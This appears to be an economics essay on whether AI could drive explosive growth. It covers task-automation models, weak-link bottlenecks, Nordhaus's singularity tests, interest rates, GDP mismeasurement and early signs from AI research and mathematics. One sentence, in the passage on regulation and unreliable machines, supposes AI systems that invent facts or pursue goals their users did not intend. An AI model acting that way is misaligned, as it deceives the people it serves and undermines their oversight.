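*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on general research for a practical reason. Including it would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, and the model's planner cannot weigh infinite future consumption against consumption today. The omission probably makes the model's growth too slow in the long run. Growth is too fast in the short run because the model assumes that software can replace people in every job without robots or other equipment.

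The amount the planner invests is the least believable result. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best investment in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion.

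Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they tried three changes to make the model more realistic:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to another.

The first change hardly affects initial investment. Adding the second lowers it from 24 to 15 percent of output. With all three changes, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is still 12 percent a year, about as fast as the fastest East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30 percent a year around full automation.

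Potlogea and Ho see the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because the growth forecasts depend on the investment. If people spend a small fraction of what the planner would, AI takes over tasks later and more slowly, and the economy has fewer chips to do them. In the model's launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI recommends using its results only as a qualitative description. Used that way, GATE supports the claim that investment could greatly strengthen the link from output to AI, but not any particular growth rate or date.

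## Tasks that cannot be automated as bottlenecks

The low thresholds in the previous section assume that σ between tasks is 1, which lets enough AI labour make up for any shortage of human labour. If σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do can become weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an example from Charles Jones. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

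### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how a sector with stagnant productivity can slow the growth of the whole economy. Suppose people want one hour of nursing with every unit of manufactured goods, whatever the prices. Factory productivity grows by 5 percent a year, while nursing productivity stays the same. At first half the workforce is in factories, so output grows by about 2.5 percent a year. As factories need fewer people, workers move into nursing. After 47 years factory productivity has risen tenfold, only 9 percent of workers are still in factories, and output grows by less than half a percent a year. Nursing has also become much more expensive relative to manufactured goods, because hospitals have to pay enough to keep nurses from leaving for factories, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

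Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, use the same idea to explain why faster computers have done so little for growth. In their model, machines receive a share of income equal to

f / Z

where f is the share of tasks that machines do and Z measures how productive they are at those tasks. With f at 0.4 and Z at 1.25, machines earn 32 percent of income. If they become twice as productive but take over no new tasks, their share halves. To keep it at 32 percent, they would have to do 80 percent of tasks. A stable capital share is therefore compatible with rapid automation, as long as machines also improve rapidly.

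Computers fit this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously.

People who do the remaining tasks can benefit. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are more radiologists now than then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

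### The gain from infinite productivity

How much would output rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed? Let X be the output of those tasks and V the output of all the others. Total output Y is given by

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a X^((σ−1)/σ) + b V^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b are constants. In competitive markets, each term's share of the total equals those tasks' share of costs. If the tasks in X have a cost share of s, the last term is therefore (1 − s) Y^((σ−1)/σ). With σ below 1 the exponents are negative, so the term with X vanishes as X becomes infinite. That leaves

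Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) Y^((σ−1)/σ)

and so

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
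| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

They prefer a σ of 0.3, which they say implies an 18 percent gain from cognitive work (the formula gives slightly more). They base this on estimates of σ between capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. σ between tasks should be lower, since firms facing higher wages can also change which tasks they automate. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, and at the top of that range the gain would be enormous.

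The 18 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the cognitive workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and were as productive as the people already there, the supply of physical labour would double. With σ at 0.3 and no additional machines, output would then rise by 48 percent. If *every* input that AI freed could move to the remaining tasks, the exponent in the formula would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ), and the gain would be 78 percent. The actual gain would fall somewhere in between, since a lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

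### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later. If a task costs $20 either way on the day of the switch and machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, the machine does it for about $14 ten years later, relative to what a person would cost. In the model,

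productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where the baseline includes people's own improvement and everything unrelated to automation. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averages 0.35 and machines' lead over people is 3.6 points. This adds up to the observed 1.2 percent.

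The paper then calculates what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Machines would have done their old tasks so cheaply that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower.

To get this figure, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In a disclaimer in the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti call this measurement the key "weak link" in the results.

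The result is very sensitive to it:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, at least | Productivity growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 points a year | No figure given |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row shows that if ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the data would no longer show that automation mattered. Automation could still have been important, because the method gives only minimum values. The method also assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. This is plausible because machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, but nobody has tested it.

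The estimate has also changed. The January version found that nearly all productivity growth would have disappeared, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

### Slow acceleration or infinite income by 2060

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. Research input is a constant share of output, so automating production also speeds up research. New ideas improve machines, and firms automate each task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. They run one set of simulations in which machines keep improving as they have in the economy as a whole, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

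| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the "business as usual" simulation, where past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. But growth in this simulation eventually reaches 19 percent a year.

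Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, income becomes infinite in both sets of simulations. If people always have to do a few percent of tasks, growth eventually falls, as in Baumol's account, to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. When past patterns continue, the simulated paths look the same for about 75 years whether or not people keep some tasks permanently.

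These forecasts are also unsettled. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones forecasts 13 percent growth in 2040 if the whole economy behaves like computing, up from almost 10 percent in the March version.

### How fast people's tasks have to disappear

As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found, growth can still explode with σ below 1 if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model shows how fast that is. Let output, and with it research spending, grow at a rate g. The resulting ideas let machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year and make people better at their own tasks at a rate h. If capital's share of income is stable, output per worker grows by h + x/(1−σ). Growth accelerates even with a constant population if this exceeds the growth in spending that produced the ideas:

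h + x/(1−σ) > g

With output growing at 3 percent, h at 0.5 percent and σ at 0.3, machines have to take over more than 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 percent, of the remaining tasks each year for growth to explode. ChatGPT's estimate for private business is 1.7 percent. That would put the American economy almost at the threshold, with the left side 98 percent as large as the right. Half that automation rate would reduce the ratio to 57 percent, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent would raise it to more than 200 percent. The forecast of steady growth rather than an explosion therefore depends on a difference far smaller than the likely error in ChatGPT's answers.

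Crossing the threshold would not immediately make growth fast. For output per worker to grow by 30 percent a year with the same σ and h, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about twelve times the historical rate. People's share of tasks would then halve every three and a half years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts such a break with the past, with growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that robots able to do general human labour should arrive around 2030, and that the remaining weak links would then mostly not involve people. It also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. That is a fair criticism of extrapolating the historical rate, but the 2030 date for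 robots also relies on extrapolation, from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links, but the speed condition suggests that the disagreement is at least as much about x as about σ.

Even a steady pace of automation can produce a late burst of growth. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year, machines are plentiful, σ is one half and workers move freely to the tasks that are left. Output is then inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks people still do. When that share falls from 100 to 99 percent, output rises by 2 percent. A fall from 10 to 9 percent raises output by 23 percent, and a fall from 2 to 1 percent quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that explosive growth near the end is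 hard to avoid if full automation is possible.

The last tasks might take much longer to automate, though. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines improve by learning from data, and people's share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20 but not halve again until year 40. Growth in the model can still be explosive once capital accumulates, but wages stagnate. Labour therefore cannot be much of a bottleneck in the model, since a scarce input would become more expensive as output grew.

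### Bottlenecks within research

Research also has weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much AI could speed up a research project with a fixed budget. About a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings, and the rest to people. With σ at one half, making machines infinitely productive at everything they already do would make research only 2.25 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a lower figure, 1.5, because it doesn't let a laboratory spend the money it saves on its remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the non-human tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

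Taking over researchers' own tasks matters much more:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These maximums assume that all machines, including laboratory equipment, are infinitely productive. AI would have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks to make research ten times as fast, however intelligent it was. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to be about a hundred times as productive as they are now for the same speed-up, and at 80 percent about ten times. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if most research tasks required manual work and equipment. The figures describe only the initial speed-up, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

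Benjamin Jones bases the σ of one half on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found roughly that value for the median field. But the study compared teams of different people, so it may be weak evidence of how well machines can make up for a shortage of people. Jones also argues that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

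Oettl notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that almost every stage of software research is digital, so the bottleneck should be weakest there.

### Regulation, delay and unreliable machines

Laws can also create weak links. A government could require human supervision of AI in hospitals and courtrooms, restrict the largest training runs or limit the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect it to slow AI without stopping it, as arms control has done with the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries that held back would give up enormous economic and military advantages. They also point to Britain's bans on skilled workers emigrating and on machinery exports. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway from the 1780s, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

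The British bans are a weak comparison, however. They tried to stop foreigners from using a technology, which is harder than stopping a domestic hospital from replacing its doctors. And if σ is low, a government can limit growth by reserving only a few essential tasks for people.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much growth is still possible when some tasks are reserved for people. If people keep 10 percent of tasks, σ is one half and every other input can move to those tasks, infinitely productive machines raise output a hundredfold. Spread over twenty years, this one-time gain amounts to growth of 26 percent a year, and over forty years, 12 percent. If people keep 25 percent of tasks and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold, or by 11 percent a year over twenty years.

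Erdil and Besiroglu use the same calculation for AI that people cannot trust. If AI systems keep inventing facts or pursuing goals their users did not intend, people will have to check their work and make the important decisions. They think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but accept that it could if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and σ was one third.

They reach the same conclusion about physical delays, and about land and energy, which would leave room for a couple of decades of very fast growth. Factories, power stations and robots take time to build, but China's economy has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and has at times reached about 15 percent. Growth of 30 percent would be double that peak, and AI would help with the building. However, China's growth was catch-up growth, which an economy at the frontier cannot rely on.

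Automation might also be slow because some tasks need far more computing power or data than others. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would mean growth of only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years, because no detailed forecast they know of has full automation requiring more than ten billion times the training computation needed for early economic effects. These forecasts are more informative about cognitive tasks than about physical work such as plumbing or nursing.

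Most of these objections are stronger when σ is low, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against treating them as independent when combining their probabilities. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Estimates for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu's near-term estimate is far lower. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75 percent in total, or less than 0.1 points a year for ten years. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), Acemoglu distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because anyone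 can check the result, from hard ones that require judgement about a particular situation.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel argued in 2024 that some of Acemoglu's empirical choices were too pessimistic, and estimated the effect at 0.7 points a year. In the example above, AI would have to cut costs by 35 percent on a fifth of the economy to have that effect. The International Center for Law & Economics traces the sharpest disagreements among such forecasts to the share of tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how much they invest in the changes it requires.

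In Acemoglu's estimate, the share of tasks is the assumption most likely to be out of date. At the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli uses, the length of the software tasks AI can complete grows almost fiftyfold in two years. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves little room for AI to speed up research, the source of most of the growth in the explosive models.

Even 0.7 points a year might not show up as faster growth. Charles Jones raises the possibility that AI, like electricity and computing before it, will only keep growth from slowing as the gains from older technologies run out.

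## How an acceleration would show in economic data

Economies heading for very different futures can look the same for decades. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth rates took about 75 years to show whether people would keep some tasks permanently. Because GDP growth is a late sign of a coming acceleration, economists have looked for earlier ones, such as income shifting from workers to the owners of machines.

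### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) gives the best-known list of signs. The list is based on a model in which computers and software improve quickly and the elasticity of substitution σ between them and labour is above 1. Computers and software then earn a growing share of income, and growth speeds up because the economy can always produce more of them. In one simulation with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Annual growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent.

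Only two of the tests were positive. The last column gives newer readings. The pay reading comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the others come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | No regular estimates |
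| Faster productivity growth | No, slowing | No clear break |
| Rising capital share | Yes, but about a century away | Still rising |
| Rapidly falling price of capital | No, except for computers | Not tracked |
| Capital growing faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over a century away | Still rising |
| Faster wage growth | No, slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

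Some of these signs depend on the model. Nordhaus expected wages to accelerate, whereas in Korinek and Suh's scenarios of rapid full automation they collapse. The Stanford economists dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. In an economy that runs on machines, for example, the ratio falls from two to one if a machine's yearly output rises from half its cost to its full cost.

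The "century away" estimates extend past trends in a straight line. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would have taken it to 80 percent around 2100. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 percent of business output outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3 percent would reach 80 percent in about 2096 at the old pace, so the record low has hardly changed the date. But a straight-line projection rules out the acceleration that the test is supposed to detect. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's article, also includes the objection that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data. And the income that workers do not receive includes monopoly profits, which can rise without automation.

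### Twelve signs, two of them strong

The Stanford lab tracks twelve signs of a transformation. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in the capital stock. It rated four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence".

To rate a sign, the lab's economists fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, then simulate how far the series would vary by chance around its 2010 level. A reading above 80 percent of the simulated values is mild evidence, and one above 95 percent is strong. Two or three of the twelve signs should pass the 80 percent threshold by chance, and six did, but several of them measure nearly the same thing. Because the baseline is 2010, a series can also be rated strong just because it kept rising as it did before AI could have mattered. The lab intends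 this, since it treats a persistent trend as evidence, but both signs rated strong are series that kept rising in this way.

The most informative of the neutral signs is capital's share of the revenue from making machines, counted along the whole supply chain. Suppose a chip factory pays 40 percent of its revenue to the owners of its equipment, 20 percent to its workers and 40 percent to suppliers, and half of the suppliers' portion goes to owners of capital. Capital's share is then 60 percent. At 100 percent, machines could reproduce without human labour. For electronics this share is flat or falling slightly, so the rise in capital's share across the economy does not come from chip production getting closer to running without human labour.

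### Productivity and the data-centre boom

Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw an AI take-off in the 2025 productivity figures. Statisticians had cut their estimate of that year's job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing. Brynjolfsson calculated from this that productivity rose about 2.7 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. On this reading, the United States is leaving the investment phase of the productivity J-curve.

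Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. So productivity growth has returned to its long-run average after the slower previous cycle. It was faster between 1996 and 2004, at 3.3 percent a year, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), but then slowed.

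The figures for total factor productivity are much weaker. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows it growing by 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, but falling by 0.4 percent after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* concludes that investment has given workers better tools without yet producing broader gains. This is evidence that AI research has not begun to speed up technological progress across the economy. It is less informative about whether machines are replacing labour, because when they do, growth can come from accumulating machines without any rise in total factor productivity.

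Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money pays for imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

GDP may also leave out part of the boom. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official figures miss most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. By 2028 the gap could reach 2 points, about the American economy's normal annual growth. Ordinary revisions matter too. The first estimate of productivity growth in the year to the third quarter, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3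 points below the later one, a difference more than three times the annual gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

Investment should respond before output does, because companies build for the demand they expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and forecasts that this would roughly double in 2026. They estimate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold to justify that spending. The companies must expect a boom of that size if they are investing sensibly, but a bubble would produce the same investment.

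### Why interest rates should rise first

Lenders also look ahead. In normal times someone who saves expects to be a little richer when the money comes back. If people expect to be far richer, they have little reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. The Euler equation from the discussion of saving gives the size of the effect:

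real interest rate = ρ + η × expected consumption growth

As before, ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a risk of extinction should also raise real interest rates, because repayment is worth nothing to someone who will not be alive to spend it. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made this argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

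Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a near-certain growth explosion than against a possible one. Suppose investors expect a 10 percent chance that growth explodes well before a 30-year bond matures. If it does, they will be so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them, so they value the bond at about 90 percent of what they otherwise would. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only 0.35 percentage points to the annual yield. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points. Rates also respond to government borrowing and inflation, so investors could take an explosion quite seriously without a noticeable effect on rates.

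Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, as the equation assumes. But if growth brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save to afford them, and rates could even fall. The extinction half of the argument also has a weakness, since people who fear a disaster may still plan mainly for futures without one.

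The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the 10-year real interest rate on US government bonds, which it rated neutral in June 2026 and mild in July. Rates are high but not clearly outside their historical range. An acceleration that investors expected in the 2040s would barely affect a 10-year bond.

### When every good explodes and GDP does not

An acceleration might never appear in GDP. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. When a good becomes very cheap, people often spend less of their income on it, so its growth counts for less.

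For example, suppose people buy four generations of goods and a new generation arrives every ten years:

| Generation | Share of spending | Growth in output | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Second | 30% | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Third | 9% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Oldest | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |

GDP grows by 2.9 percent a year. Ten years later, each good has moved down a row, the oldest is practically free, and a new one is in the top row. Each good's growth rises from 1 to 50 percent a year over its lifetime, but GDP grows by 2.9 percent a year in every decade.

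Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, derives an extreme case from people's preferences. The output of each good becomes infinite at a finite date, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods, and GDP grows at a constant rate throughout. He compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

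New goods can make GDP growth a misleading guide to whether people are better off. Suppose food is the only good and its output grows by 5 percent a year. After twenty years, GDP has risen 2.7-fold. If people also spend half their money on string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year, GDP rises only 1.8-fold, although people have just as much food and also have music. If the quartets then disband, GDP falls and ends up even further below the level it would have reached without them, although food output is the same.

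Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions, which is clearly false. It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Trammell tentatively suggests that new goods help explain why growth at the frontier has been so steady, and *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) bases a theory of stable growth on a constant flow of new goods. If new goods do steady growth in this way, two centuries of steady growth are weaker evidence against an acceleration in technology than they seem.

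No single measure could replace GDP for every purpose. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how fast an economy consumes natural resources. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) measure living standards by how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which rises as life becomes more worth living. They mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous fortune.

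### Signs from AI research

If AI research accelerates first, the earliest evidence will come from AI companies and the groups that test their systems. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

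A time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months, instead of the 131 days Tadepalli used, would raise his estimate of returns to capability by about a fifth if nothing else changed. But a software intelligence explosion also requires high enough returns to efficiency, and those would still be only just above the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and happens 85 percent of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Time horizons, the most widely followed measure, are therefore weak evidence of whether returns to efficiency are high enough, which is the condition most likely to fail. A better test would be how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed set of tasks is falling.

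Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, and other developers publish different statistics, so nobody can yet combine them into one measure. Leading a piece of work is also different from doing all its tasks. If AI did 26 percent of software research tasks everywhere, it would still have to do about 11 percent of all other tasks, including those in chip research, to meet Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' condition for explosive growth.

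### Mathematics as an economy of pure knowledge

Mathematics needs no laboratories or factories, and a computer can check a formal proof, so it avoids most of the physical bottlenecks in other fields. If machine research can produce sudden progress in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the annual rate of 64 is sixteen times that period's single-year record of four. Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

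This is good evidence that replacing researchers can cause a jump in a field's output, but not that there is a feedback loop, because a new theorem does not usually lead to more AI mathematicians or more computers to run them on. The progress came from better AI, which was developed outside mathematics. In the ideas production function, a jump in R raised A. If β is positive and AI stopped improving, progress would slow as the remaining problems got harder. The count cannot be used to estimate β either, because nobody knows how much research input rose, and a list of 100 problems runs out even if mathematics keeps accelerating.

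The direct effect of an acceleration in mathematics on GDP would be close to zero, since mathematicians do not sell theorems. A field that produces only knowledge can be transformed within months without any visible change in the national accounts.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the mathematical results.

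Forecasts of this kind have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of them with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent by September. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

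These were errors about AI, though, and forecasts of economic growth have a different record. So far, little evidence supports the forecasts that rapid growth would come soon. A forecaster can underestimate AI and still overestimate its effect on GDP.

Trammell's median forecast is that growth will eventually peak at about ten times its present rate. He sees a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently keep growth below that level. If AI automates everything, the middle half of his forecast range for peak growth is ten to a trillion times today's rate.

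### Which signs come first

The models differ more in the order of their signs than in the signs themselves.

| Mechanism | First sign | Later sign |
|---|---|---|
| Population and invention | Faster population growth | Rising income, once births cannot keep up |
| Schooling | Higher return to schooling, more enrolment | Smaller families, faster income growth |
| Coordination and general-purpose technologies | Heavy investment with little measured gain | A jump in output per worker |
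| Machines replace workers | Rising capital share along whole supply chains | Faster growth without faster technological progress |
| Machines replace researchers | Research budgets move from salaries to computing | Faster growth in total factor productivity |
| AI software improves itself | Software progress speeds up on a fixed stock of computers | New abilities outside AI research, then output |
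| Software, chips and output reinforce one another | Computing per dollar improves faster, more investment in chips | Faster growth in most industries |
| Weak links hold growth back | Higher prices and wages for work only people can do | Growth slows again |

The table excludes interest rates because they depend on what people expect, so they could rise first whichever of these mechanisms is operating, or even if none of them is.

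The United States currently has heavy investment and weak total factor productivity, which could be the early stage of either a general-purpose technology or an investment boom that fails. The next few years of productivity data should help distinguish the two, but a software intelligence explosion might happen too quickly for that. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Only six quarterly productivity figures would be released in that time, and the last would still be subject to revision.
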